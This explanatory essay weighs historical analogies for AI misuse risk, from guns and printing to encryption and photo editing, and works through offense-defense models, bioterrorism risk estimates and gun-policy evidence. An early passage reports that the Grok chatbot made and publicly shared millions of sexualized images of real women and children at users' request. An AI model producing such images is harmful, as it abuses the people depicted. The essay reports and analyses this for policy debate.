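# Which historical comparisons fit the risk of AI misuse: firearms, printing, encryption, genetics kits and photo editing

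## Why do people compare AI misuse to guns, printing and encryption?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence by a person or group to harm others. The term excludes accidents and AI systems that act against their users' wishes. Much of the argument about misuse concerns whether ordinary people should be able to get and use capable AI without special permission. People on every side want to know whether such wide access will be manageable, meaning that societies can bear the harm and can reduce it without giving up general use. They have little experience to go on, because the public has had general-purpose chatbots only since late 2022, and today's can do far more than the early ones could. So they look at what happened with older technologies that also spread widely, such as firearms, the printing press, encryption software, home genetic engineering kits and photo editing.

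In the summer of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), that a "balance of power" should be the foundation of AI safety. Three days later David Wroe, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compared this to the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026), which Open Forum reprinted as *Balance of terror*, he asked readers to imagine giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He argued that nothing guarantees that a law-abiding majority with AI can cancel out criminals and terrorists with AI, and that even if a stable balance exists, the world might go through a period of carnage before reaching it.

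The next day, the gun-rights columnist Knighton (2026) used the same comparison to argue the opposite in *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere*. He objected that gun death totals combine suicides, accidents, murders and justifiable homicides, and that they leave out defensive uses of guns, which he put at between 500,000 and a couple of million a year. He concluded that if this is the best case against wide access, AI should go everywhere. Neither writer spends much effort on whether AI is like a gun. They disagree about guns, so learning more about AI wouldn't settle their dispute.

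In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) also uses handguns, but to make a more modest argument. He notes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, yet grocery stores don't stock them beside the snacks, because people want some friction between a violent impulse and the act. For the same reason, he would like popular chatbots to refuse to help with a hack or a murder. He concedes that other models will help, and he wants open models to be as good as closed ones. He argues only that ready help with violence should not be the norm for billions of users.

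Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite its history to warn against what they call extraordinary interventions on AI. These are restrictions that rest on anticipated harm, fall on people who have hurt nobody, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The essay recalls that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed compulsory backdoors, arguing that criminals would otherwise communicate beyond the reach of the police. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see governments invest in resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whoever holds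 the technology.

### What misuse covers, and how people get AI

"Misuse" covers crimes that have little in common. Some are old crimes committed with a new tool. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) puts consumer scams and identity theft in this group and argues that pre-digital remedies still apply to them.

Sexual image abuse has become widespread. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

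Hacking is another kind of misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to cause real trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which defend their systems poorly. AI could also help people make biological weapons. AI is dual use, meaning that it has both valuable legitimate uses and harmful ones. For example, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that a model able to assist in drug design may also help someone make a new pathogen.

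Whether a comparison fits depends on which misuse it is about. A person who wants to humiliate a classmate with a forged picture needs only a photograph and one typed sentence, and such pictures already have millions of victims. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as advice. Such an attack may never happen, but a single success could kill far more people than any number of forged pictures. Photo editing might therefore be a useful comparison for forged pictures but not for a biological attack. Many people who compare AI to an older technology do not say which misuse they mean.

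These comparisons are often vague about access too. Most people use AI through a service that runs on a company's computers, so the company can refuse a request, keep a record of it, close an account or change the model quickly. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download them, run the model privately and alter it, and no one can recall the copies.

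In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, explains what this means for a dissident planning a protest. A company that runs an AI service can read her questions, and a government can demand them. The company also usually requires a credit card from a bank it trusts. Running a model on her own laptop avoids both problems. The same properties worry Wroe, because a user who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig similarly argues in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) that at some level of capability the risk of misuse is too great, regardless of what people can learn from published weights.

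Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, and people adopt new open models quickly. In July 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models were advanced general-purpose systems less than a year old. The friction Miessler describes depends on most people using services, or at least models that refuse harmful requests by default. Much of the force of the encryption comparison comes from software that anyone can copy.

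### What people infer from each comparison

Supporters of restriction infer from firearms that a dangerous tool in more hands means more victims, whatever most owners intend. Their opponents infer that defenders need the tool as well. Zuckerberg makes the second argument most fully in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published in August 2026. He argues that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everybody had it, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in every system. He adds that police and armies have more weapons than private citizens do, and that defenders will likewise have more computing power to run the same models. Gladstein argues similarly that activists who face a dictatorship equipped with AI cannot resist it without AI. Wroe replies that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats, and that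 a strategy which needs an exception for the most dangerous use may not be reliable for the others.

People usually compare AI to printing to argue for openness. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that limiting access to AI for security reasons is like limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and he called it "medieval obscurantism", according to a transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He said much the same that month about a US order that kept foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, as TechCentral.ie reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The comparison implies that AI spreads knowledge and that people who block knowledge do so to keep control.

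The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the printing press as a warning. According to Philosophy Now's summary, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he says printers fed the witch hunts of roughly 1500 to 1700 by flooding Europe with stories of a vast Satanic conspiracy. A Brookings commentary notes that no authority could control the presses themselves because others could copy Gutenberg's design. It concludes that governments should oversee the effects of AI and give up on controlling the technology.

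Opponents of AI controls cite encryption as evidence that governments cannot contain software, that trying to do so burdens honest users, and that officials may misjudge what they are trying to suppress. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that the larger danger is a hasty response, which may sacrifice the durability and generality that make law worth having. Supporters of controls can reply that encryption mostly protects what its users already have, while a model that finds software flaws can either protect its user's system or break into a stranger's. On this view, the good outcome with encryption is weak evidence that AI will turn out well.

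Genetic engineering kits are cheap sets of materials that let hobbyists alter the genes of bacteria at home. People who cite them infer that tools and instructions can spread without attacks following, because the hard part of making a biological weapon is something else. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is getting materials, using specialized equipment and having tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to write down. Zuckerberg argues similarly that people have been able to make harmful chemical compounds for decades and it has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He also admits that there are few precedents to go on. Others worry that an AI system, unlike a kit, might supply some of the missing skill by answering questions at every step.

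The comparison with photo editing supports the view that AI forgery is an old offense committed with a faster tool, so the blame belongs to the user. X's safety team took a similar position on the Grok affair, stating that anyone who prompts Grok for illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* rejects the comparison because Photoshop, the best-known photo editor, does not publish what its users make, whereas Grok posted its pictures straight to a social network. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* grants that Photoshop can also be used to undress people in pictures, though with more effort. The two sides disagree about how much that difference in effort matters. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) argues that the difference goes beyond effort, since a generative model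 can learn a person's likeness and recreate it in any scene, while older tools warped an existing picture.

### Picking the history that suits

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson has observed that people use history selectively in these arguments, both to reassure and to dismiss. Zuckerberg, for example, writes that every transformative advance raised fears that people would be left behind, and that each time humanity came out with more prosperity, health and freedom. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites a magazine's 1964 announcement that an age of famine had begun. Such lists include only warnings that failed, and someone could also list warnings that came true, such as those about leaded petrol and asbestos. Some forecasts also fail because people act on them. Plant breeders,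 for instance, did much to prevent the famines predicted for the 1960s and 1970s.

People who fear the worst from AI also choose their comparisons selectively. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) passes over electricity, ordinary software and the printing press, and finds a "more productive" comparison in nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that the case for the nuclear comparison often rests on the size of the potential harm. But the size of the harm is a large part of what the parties dispute. Choosing nuclear weapons because AI could be catastrophic therefore assumes the answer, as does choosing the printing press because AI is a source of knowledge.

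Kapoor and Narayanan argue against strong intervention, but they are more careful than most and include evidence that doesn't help their case. They report that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They also note that Americans accepted a large growth in government surveillance after dynamite appeared.

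### How an argument by analogy works

People who make these comparisons argue that AI shares certain features with an older technology, so wide access to AI should turn out the way wide access to that technology did. This reasoning works only if the shared features caused the earlier outcome. For example, encryption and AI are both software, both have been subject to American export controls, and both have passionate defenders among programmers. If the controls on encryption failed because anyone could copy a short program, then the comparison depends on how easily people can copy AI models, and the programmers' support is irrelevant.

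An argument from historical comparison can be wrong even when every similarity it cites is real. AI may lack the feature that produced the outcome in the older case, or it may have another feature that prevents that outcome, such as the ability to supply skill that a technology once required of its operator. A missing feature can also be informative. Kapoor and Narayanan mention nuclear weapons mainly to say that controls on them were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent.

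Miessler's argument holds up fairly well under this test because he names the feature he thinks matters, which is friction. Friction stops people who act on impulse, and some people who ask a chatbot for help with violence are surely acting on impulse. It does much less against someone willing to spend an afternoon setting up a model without safeguards, and he does not claim otherwise. The dispute between Wroe and Knighton holds up less well. An armed citizen protects himself by threatening or shooting an attacker in front of him, while someone defending a hospital's computers mostly repairs flaws before an intruder arrives. Even a perfect count of defensive gun uses would therefore be of very little help in predicting whether the hospital's repairs will come in time.

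## How can one tell whether such a comparison holds?

To check whether AI shares the features that decided how an older technology turned out, one has to describe both in the same terms. Three measures are enough for most purposes: how many resources an attack takes compared with a defense, how fast the resources needed to cause harm fall, and what a government can still do once many people have the technology.

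### The cost of attack and defense

The offense-defense balance is the cost of carrying out a given attack compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage.

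Such an advantage does not guarantee safety, since an attacker with $4 million to spend still wins. The number of targets also matters. If a hundred towns each spend $1 million on defense, they spend $100 million in total, but a raider who is content with any one of them needs only $3 million.

The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants. An army trying to hold a city needs far more resources than a saboteur trying to burn part of it down. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes more appropriate to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, and they define it for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The target matters too. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that organizations with little money and old computer systems cannot absorb AI defenses, even though their attackers have AI. The result depends as well on what counts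 as a successful defense. In contests between AI agents on live computer systems, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between attack and defense once a defense counted only if it kept the system running.

The ratio can also change when both sides spend more. Lynn-Jones's example implies that if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million beats $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show why that may be wrong. If a country builds a wall along half of its border, an invader can go around it. Twice the money buys a complete wall, which is much more than twice as useful. Before the Second World War, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its eastern fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap.

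Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. If both search at random, the attacker can expect to find A × (N − D) / N flaws that the defender has missed. In a program with ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 again if each finds nine. Once both find all ten, the attacker has none. Although the two sides are evenly matched throughout, extra effort first helps the attacker and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

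The model supports both Zuckerberg's hope about the eventual outcome and Wroe's fear about the transition. These results depend heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that no new flaws appear in the meantime. If programmers add flaws faster than anyone finds them, the defender never catches up. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the simple formula suggests.

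Some conflicts may never reach the stage that favors defense. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Out of ten missiles, two get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, twenty get through. The ship can't solve this by firing far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, growth on both sides eventually helps a defender who can cover every point of attack, provided that covering a point stops the attack there.

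*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives another reason not to treat the ratio as fixed. In its model, an attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also wears down the other side's defenses. The second effect is zero until the defender has built something, so a measurement taken at the start of an arms race will miss it. Experts have misjudged the balance even for weapons that already existed. Garfinkel and Dafoe recall in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) that most analysts before the First World War failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage far toward defense.

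### Falling costs and the reach of the state

The cost curve shows how the money, skill and time needed to achieve a fixed result fall over the years. The result has to stay the same for the figures to be comparable. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For misuse, the fixed result should be the harm itself, because a cheaper ingredient may make little difference if another part of the attack is the main obstacle.

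Skill can matter more than money, because a complicated attack can fail at any of its steps. *Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological attacks, finds that the most likely attacker is a powerful one, even though there are far more weak ones. But weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each step and a state laboratory has a 95% chance. With ten steps, the laboratory succeeds 60% of the time and the amateur about once in a thousand tries. With three steps, the laboratory succeeds 86% of the time and the amateur 12.5%. If a hundred amateurs try for every laboratory that does, a ten-step attack probably comes from the laboratory, and a three-step attack almost certainly comes from an amateur. A tool that removes steps, or guides a beginner through them, can therefore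 make amateurs the more likely source of an attack.

State capacity is what a government can detect, forbid, punish or repair in practice. It may be much less than the law provides for, since a ban achieves little if the police cannot tell who is breaking it. But a government that fails to prevent an attack can still vaccinate people, compensate victims or restore a damaged network, so its capacity may be greater than it seems. Control is easiest where there is a chokepoint, which is a material, supplier, device or service that most users need, such as enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. A company that runs a popular chatbot is also a chokepoint, but not for people who run an open-weight model at home.

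### What would count as failure

The word "manageable" would be meaningless if no technology could fail to qualify. A technology is manageable only if societies can both bear the harm it causes and reduce that harm without giving up general use, so it can fail on either condition.

The harm may be more than a society can bear. Judging this requires a threshold set in advance, since people tend to get used to whatever has already happened. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out which dangers call for safeguards, puts "severe harm" at $100 billion, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI. But a national total can't be the only threshold, because forged sexual pictures can devastate thousands of people without showing up in any economic statistic.

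A technology can also fail if its harm is bearable but can't be reduced on acceptable terms. The harm may keep rising despite serious efforts, or fall only after ordinary people lose the technology. Asbestos fails in the second way. Its deaths came from normal use rather than misuse, but many countries concluded that they could stop them only by banning the material. Some technologies are too new to judge, and that doesn't count as passing.

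### Frequent harm and rare catastrophe

A simple formula shows how wide access turns into harm:

Expected harm per year = people with access × share who try to misuse it × chance of success × damage per success

As a tool's cost falls, more people can get it, and their chance of success may rise. The offense-defense balance affects both the chance of success and the damage. A capable state can deter people from trying, stop some of those who do and limit the damage afterwards. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from a tool. The harm a tool adds is the harm people can do with it minus the harm the same people could have done without it.

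The following table applies the formula to two imaginary tools. One helps people write fraudulent messages, and the other helps them make a weapon capable of mass killing.

| | Fraud tool | Weapon tool |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
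| Successes per year | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| Damage per success | $2,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $1 billion |

The weapon tool does a hundred times as much expected harm as the fraud tool. But after thirty years, the fraud tool will have been used in about 150,000 successful frauds, while there is a 74% chance that the weapon tool will have caused no catastrophe. Someone who compared the two histories would then probably think the weapon tool harmless. Thirty years without a catastrophe is fairly good evidence that one doesn't happen every five years, but it is too short a period to tell whether one happens every hundred years or every thousand. At $100 billion per catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year in the first case and $100 million in the second.

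Righetti uses a longer version of the formula to estimate the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimates how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. His baseline is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic and about 2,000 expected deaths each year. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance rises to about 1% and expected yearly deaths to 14,000.

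His 90% range for that last figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave a lower central estimate of 8,000, also with a very wide range. Observation can't narrow these ranges much, because thirty years without an epidemic of this kind would be 96% likely if the true risk were 0.15% a year and still 74% likely if it were 1%. Such estimates therefore rest mostly on judgments about each term. Critics can reasonably dispute any of these judgments, but the formula makes clear which term they are disputing.

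Data on past attacks support the same conclusion. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites research finding that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, in which most events are small and a few are enormous. A chemical or biological attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for larger attacks, each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as much to expected deaths as the one before. Most of the expected harm would then come from attacks larger than any on record, although the pattern may well break down before that scale.

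Frequent harms are easier to count than rare ones, but people do not always count them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

### Does the balance ever change much?

Much of this measuring would be unnecessary if the offense-defense balance hardly ever changed, which is roughly what Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He adds that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither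 disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who expect AI to upset the balance.

Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers are also defenders. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes the attacker less safe. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* instead attributes the stability to defenders adapting. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any effective defense that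 cost less than the carrier.

Defenders surely adapt, but this weakens the evidence from war deaths. If they spend more on security whenever attack becomes easier, deaths can stay level while the balance between attack and defense shifts a long way, and the change shows up in security budgets instead. Readers also objected that adaptation takes time and that a cheap enough defense may not exist.

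Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, argued that war deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance because many other things affect them. He pointed to apparent shifts missing from the graph, such as the advantage castles gave defenders until cannon overcame them. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, adds that a strong defense can prolong a war and so increase deaths, as in the First World War. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds something similar in a formal model. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. States do worst when the attacker's advantage is moderate, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars.

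The political scientist James Fearon goes further in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a 1997 draft paper, arguing that the record of military technology reverses the conventional view that easier attack leads to more war. One of his reasons, as Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize it, is that easy attack makes the result of a war less predictable, so cautious leaders may avoid starting one. If scholars can't agree on whether easier attack raises or lowers the number of deaths, a steady number of deaths can't show that the balance between offense and defense stayed the same.

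Cullen also notes that a temporary advantage can be enough, because a people wiped out by an invader gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. He also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier over the centuries. Vasco Grilo replied that there have been too few extreme wars to establish a trend, and Cullen said this had moved him a good way toward Grilo's position. Tabarrok's claim that war deaths show no clear trend holds up fairly well after these exchanges, but what he infers from it does not.

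For AI misuse, the main difficulty is that states fight most wars, and the balance between two states can stay the same while a single person becomes able to kill many more people. Wei Dai, another of Tabarrok's readers, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. He has no territory to hold and may not care whether he survives. David Manheim concluded that if the need to defend oneself explains past stability, people should worry more about AI-assisted biological weapons, where that restraint is missing. Stewart gave improvised explosives as an example of a cheap weapon that forces defenders to take very expensive precautions.

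Tabarrok's other evidence does cover individuals, but it tracks the price of inputs. Building a virus, releasing it and starting an epidemic takes more than reading a genome. Because there have been few attacks even though sequencing is cheap, we can infer that sequencing was not the main obstacle. We can infer much less about what would happen if the main obstacle became easy to overcome. The evidence on computing is better, since criminals have had fast computers and strong motives for decades. Even there, another reader remarked that governments keep so much of their hacking secret that outsiders can hardly judge the balance.

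In 2026 the debate turned to a more basic objection, that there is no single balance between attack and defense to be stable or unstable. It was aimed at people who hope to make the world safe by speeding up "defensive" technologies. Each pair of opponents has its own ratio, and two countries at war have two, since either might attack. A technology that protects someone in one conflict may also encourage an attack in another. For example, a vaccine is defensive, but a government that had secretly vaccinated its own population could release the disease at less risk to itself. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that the same AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another, depending on how people develop, release and control it. A comparison with an older technology should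 therefore specify who attacks whom, and for what purpose, because "defenders won" is too vague to apply to AI.

### What a handful of cases can hide

The older technologies in this debate are still in use. Societies have abandoned or banned others, or never let them spread, and people rarely think of those as examples of wide access. Someone who studies only the technologies that ordinary people kept will find that most were manageable, because unmanageable ones are less likely to be in that group.

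The writer Gwern gave an extreme example of this problem in reply to Tabarrok. Physicists have long thought it feasible to build nuclear bombs far larger than any in existence, or bombs designed to poison land with radiation. No graph of war deaths includes them, because nobody has used one. Only a few governments have ever been able to build such weapons, so the fact that none did is weak evidence of what would happen if millions of people could. The whole human record has the same problem. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* noted that if the balance had ever shifted far enough to end humanity, nobody would be here to look back on it.

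Outcomes also depend on policy. The number of presidents killed by gunfire depends on the Secret Service's work as well as the range of a rifle, so a low number doesn't show that protection is unnecessary. When a technology has turned out well, supporters of openness tend to credit the technology, while supporters of control tend to credit the rules. With only five cases that differ in many ways, both groups can usually find a pattern that fits their view.

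Comparisons within a single technology are more informative than comparisons between technologies. When one country tightens its rules and a similar country does not, both have much the same technology, so any later difference in harm is more likely to come from the rules. A sudden change in price or availability under unchanged laws gives similar evidence about the technology. These comparisons can still mislead, since countries often change their laws because harm is already rising. Researchers have far more such comparisons for some technologies than for others, and the most for firearms, which dozens of countries regulate in very different ways.

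## Did wide access to firearms prove manageable?

Similar guns are on sale in Zurich, Toronto and Chicago, but Americans shoot one another far more often than the Swiss or Canadians do. The table shows civilian gun ownership and rounded death rates. The ownership figures are for 2017 and come from the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva whose worldwide estimate is the most widely used. The death rates come from national statistics for the early 2020s.

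| Country | Civilian guns per 100 people | Gun deaths per 100,000 people a year | Gun homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 121 | 14 | 5 |
| Canada | 35 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Switzerland | 28 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Brazil | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| England and Wales | 5 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| Japan | 0.3 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Countries with more guns do not reliably have more killings. Brazil has less than a third as many guns per person as Switzerland but roughly eighty times the rate of gun homicide.

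Most gun deaths in Switzerland are suicides, as were about 27,300 of the 46,728 in the United States in 2023. Access to a gun probably has a large effect on suicide rates. The research organization RAND (2026) reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates among American states, more than any other factor it examined. But AI misuse means harming others, so the homicide figures are the better comparison.

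Much of the difference between countries lies in who can get a gun and what they may do with it. Swiss buyers need a permit for most guns, and few civilians may carry a loaded one in public. Canadians must pass a safety course and get a license, and the government froze handgun sales in 2022. Japan bans handguns, and anyone who wants a shotgun must attend a class, pass tests and undergo a police background check. More than half of U.S. states let adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit.

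Gun laws explain only part of the difference between countries. Brazil's were stricter than America's for years, but drug gangs fight over territory there and the police solve only a minority of murders. A table of countries can't separate the effect of a law from the effects of poverty, gangs and policing.

### Which gun laws reduce deaths?

Changes within one country give better evidence, though even these can be hard to interpret. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns. Simon Chapman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the country had 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reform and none in the 20 years after it. Gun deaths also fell faster after the reform than before it, but so did suicides and homicides by other means, and Chapman's team concluded that they could not credit the law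 with the fall in gun deaths. The reform did not prevent all later mass shootings, since two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri dropped its requirement in 2007. Researchers at Johns Hopkins estimated that Connecticut's gun homicide rate over the next ten years was about 40% lower than it would otherwise have been, and that Missouri's rose by about a quarter. Two states are a small sample, but opposite results after opposite changes in the law are harder to attribute to a national trend.

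RAND has reviewed the evidence on gun policy for a decade. The fifth edition of its report, *The Science of Gun Policy*, draws on 207 studies of 18 types of policy. RAND is more confident than in earlier editions that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. According to We Are The Mighty, RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that laws requiring adults to keep guns away from children reduce suicides, accidental shootings and homicides among young people.

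Most other effects remain uncertain. RAND grades evidence as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, and few combinations of a policy and an outcome rise above inconclusive, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. An inconclusive grade means researchers can't tell whether the law works, which is different from finding that it doesn't. It is hard to isolate one law's effect, partly because states often pass several gun laws at once and guns cross state borders easily.

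Politicians tend to sound more certain than researchers about whether gun laws work. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026), from the California governor's office, describes the state's protection orders as tools "proven to prevent tragedy". It reports that people used orders that temporarily disarm a dangerous person in 58 cases of threatened mass shootings in the orders' first three years. Nobody knows how many of those threats would have ended in a shooting, and The Trace reported in 2024 that there was still too little research to judge such orders with much confidence. The governor's office also says California's gun death rate reached a record low in 2024, 49% below that of the rest of the country. That is consistent with strict laws helping, but California differs from other states in many other ways.

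On this evidence, access to guns is manageable in Switzerland and Canada, where hunters and sport shooters keep their guns and killings are fairly rare. Whether it is manageable in the United States depends on what rate of gun homicide is considered acceptable. If the limit had been set in advance at one per 100,000 people, the American rate would be five times too high. People who value the right to own a gun very highly might accept a higher limit, and could add that gun homicides have fallen a good deal since 2021 without a general ban.

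### Do armed defenders cancel armed attackers?

Knighton's argument for wide access relied on large numbers of defensive gun uses, but estimates of that number differ by a factor of more than twenty. In 1995 the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz extrapolated roughly 2.5 million defensive uses a year from a telephone survey of about 5,000 adults. The federal government's far larger survey of crime victims implies fewer than 100,000.

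David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, argued that telephone surveys greatly overestimate how often rare events happen. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 really used a gun in self-defense last year, and that one in 100 of the others wrongly say they did, because they misremember the date or want to look brave. The survey will find about 11 defensive users per 1,000 adults, eleven times the true number. Real users who deny using a gun can't offset this error, because there are so few of them. But the federal survey probably does miss some real users. Its interviewers ask about self-defense only after a person reports having been the victim of a crime, and some people may not want to tell a government interviewer about their gun.

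Even a perfect count of defensive gun uses wouldn't show what would have happened without the gun. Hemenway and Sara Solnick used the federal survey to study more than 14,000 crimes in which the victim was present. Victims used a gun in 127 of them. About 4.1% were injured after using a gun, compared with 4.2% after protective action of any kind, including running away and calling the police. The sample of gun users is small, and people who reach for a gun may face worse attackers, so this is only weak evidence that guns protect no better than the alternatives.

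Right-to-carry laws, also called "shall-issue" laws, offer a more direct test of the claim. They require officials to give a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets fixed conditions, so the number of armed people on the street rises after a known date. The economists John Lott and David Mustard argued in 1997 that such laws had reduced violent crime. They reasoned that criminals can't tell who is armed, so a few armed citizens deter attacks on everyone. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council found that such results changed with the years and statistical methods researchers chose, and concluded that the evidence did not show that the laws either raised or lowered violent crime. One member dissented because he thought the evidence of a fall in murders held up.

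Later work mostly contradicts Lott. John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber (2019) compared each state that adopted such a law with a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier crime rates closely matched its own. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was about 13 to 15% higher than in the mixture. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave its highest rating to the finding that shall-issue laws increase firearm violence. It reached the same conclusion about stand-your-ground laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using deadly force.

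Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell argued that Donohue's results depend on a few states and on the choice of method. Another objection is that permit holders commit fewer crimes than other adults, so it seems odd that arming them would increase violence. To look for an explanation, Donohue and other colleagues studied 47 large cities. They estimated that after right-to-carry laws, gun thefts rose by about 35% and the share of violent crimes the police solved fell by about 13%. If these estimates are right, law-abiding permit holders may unintentionally supply criminals with guns that are stolen from their parked cars.

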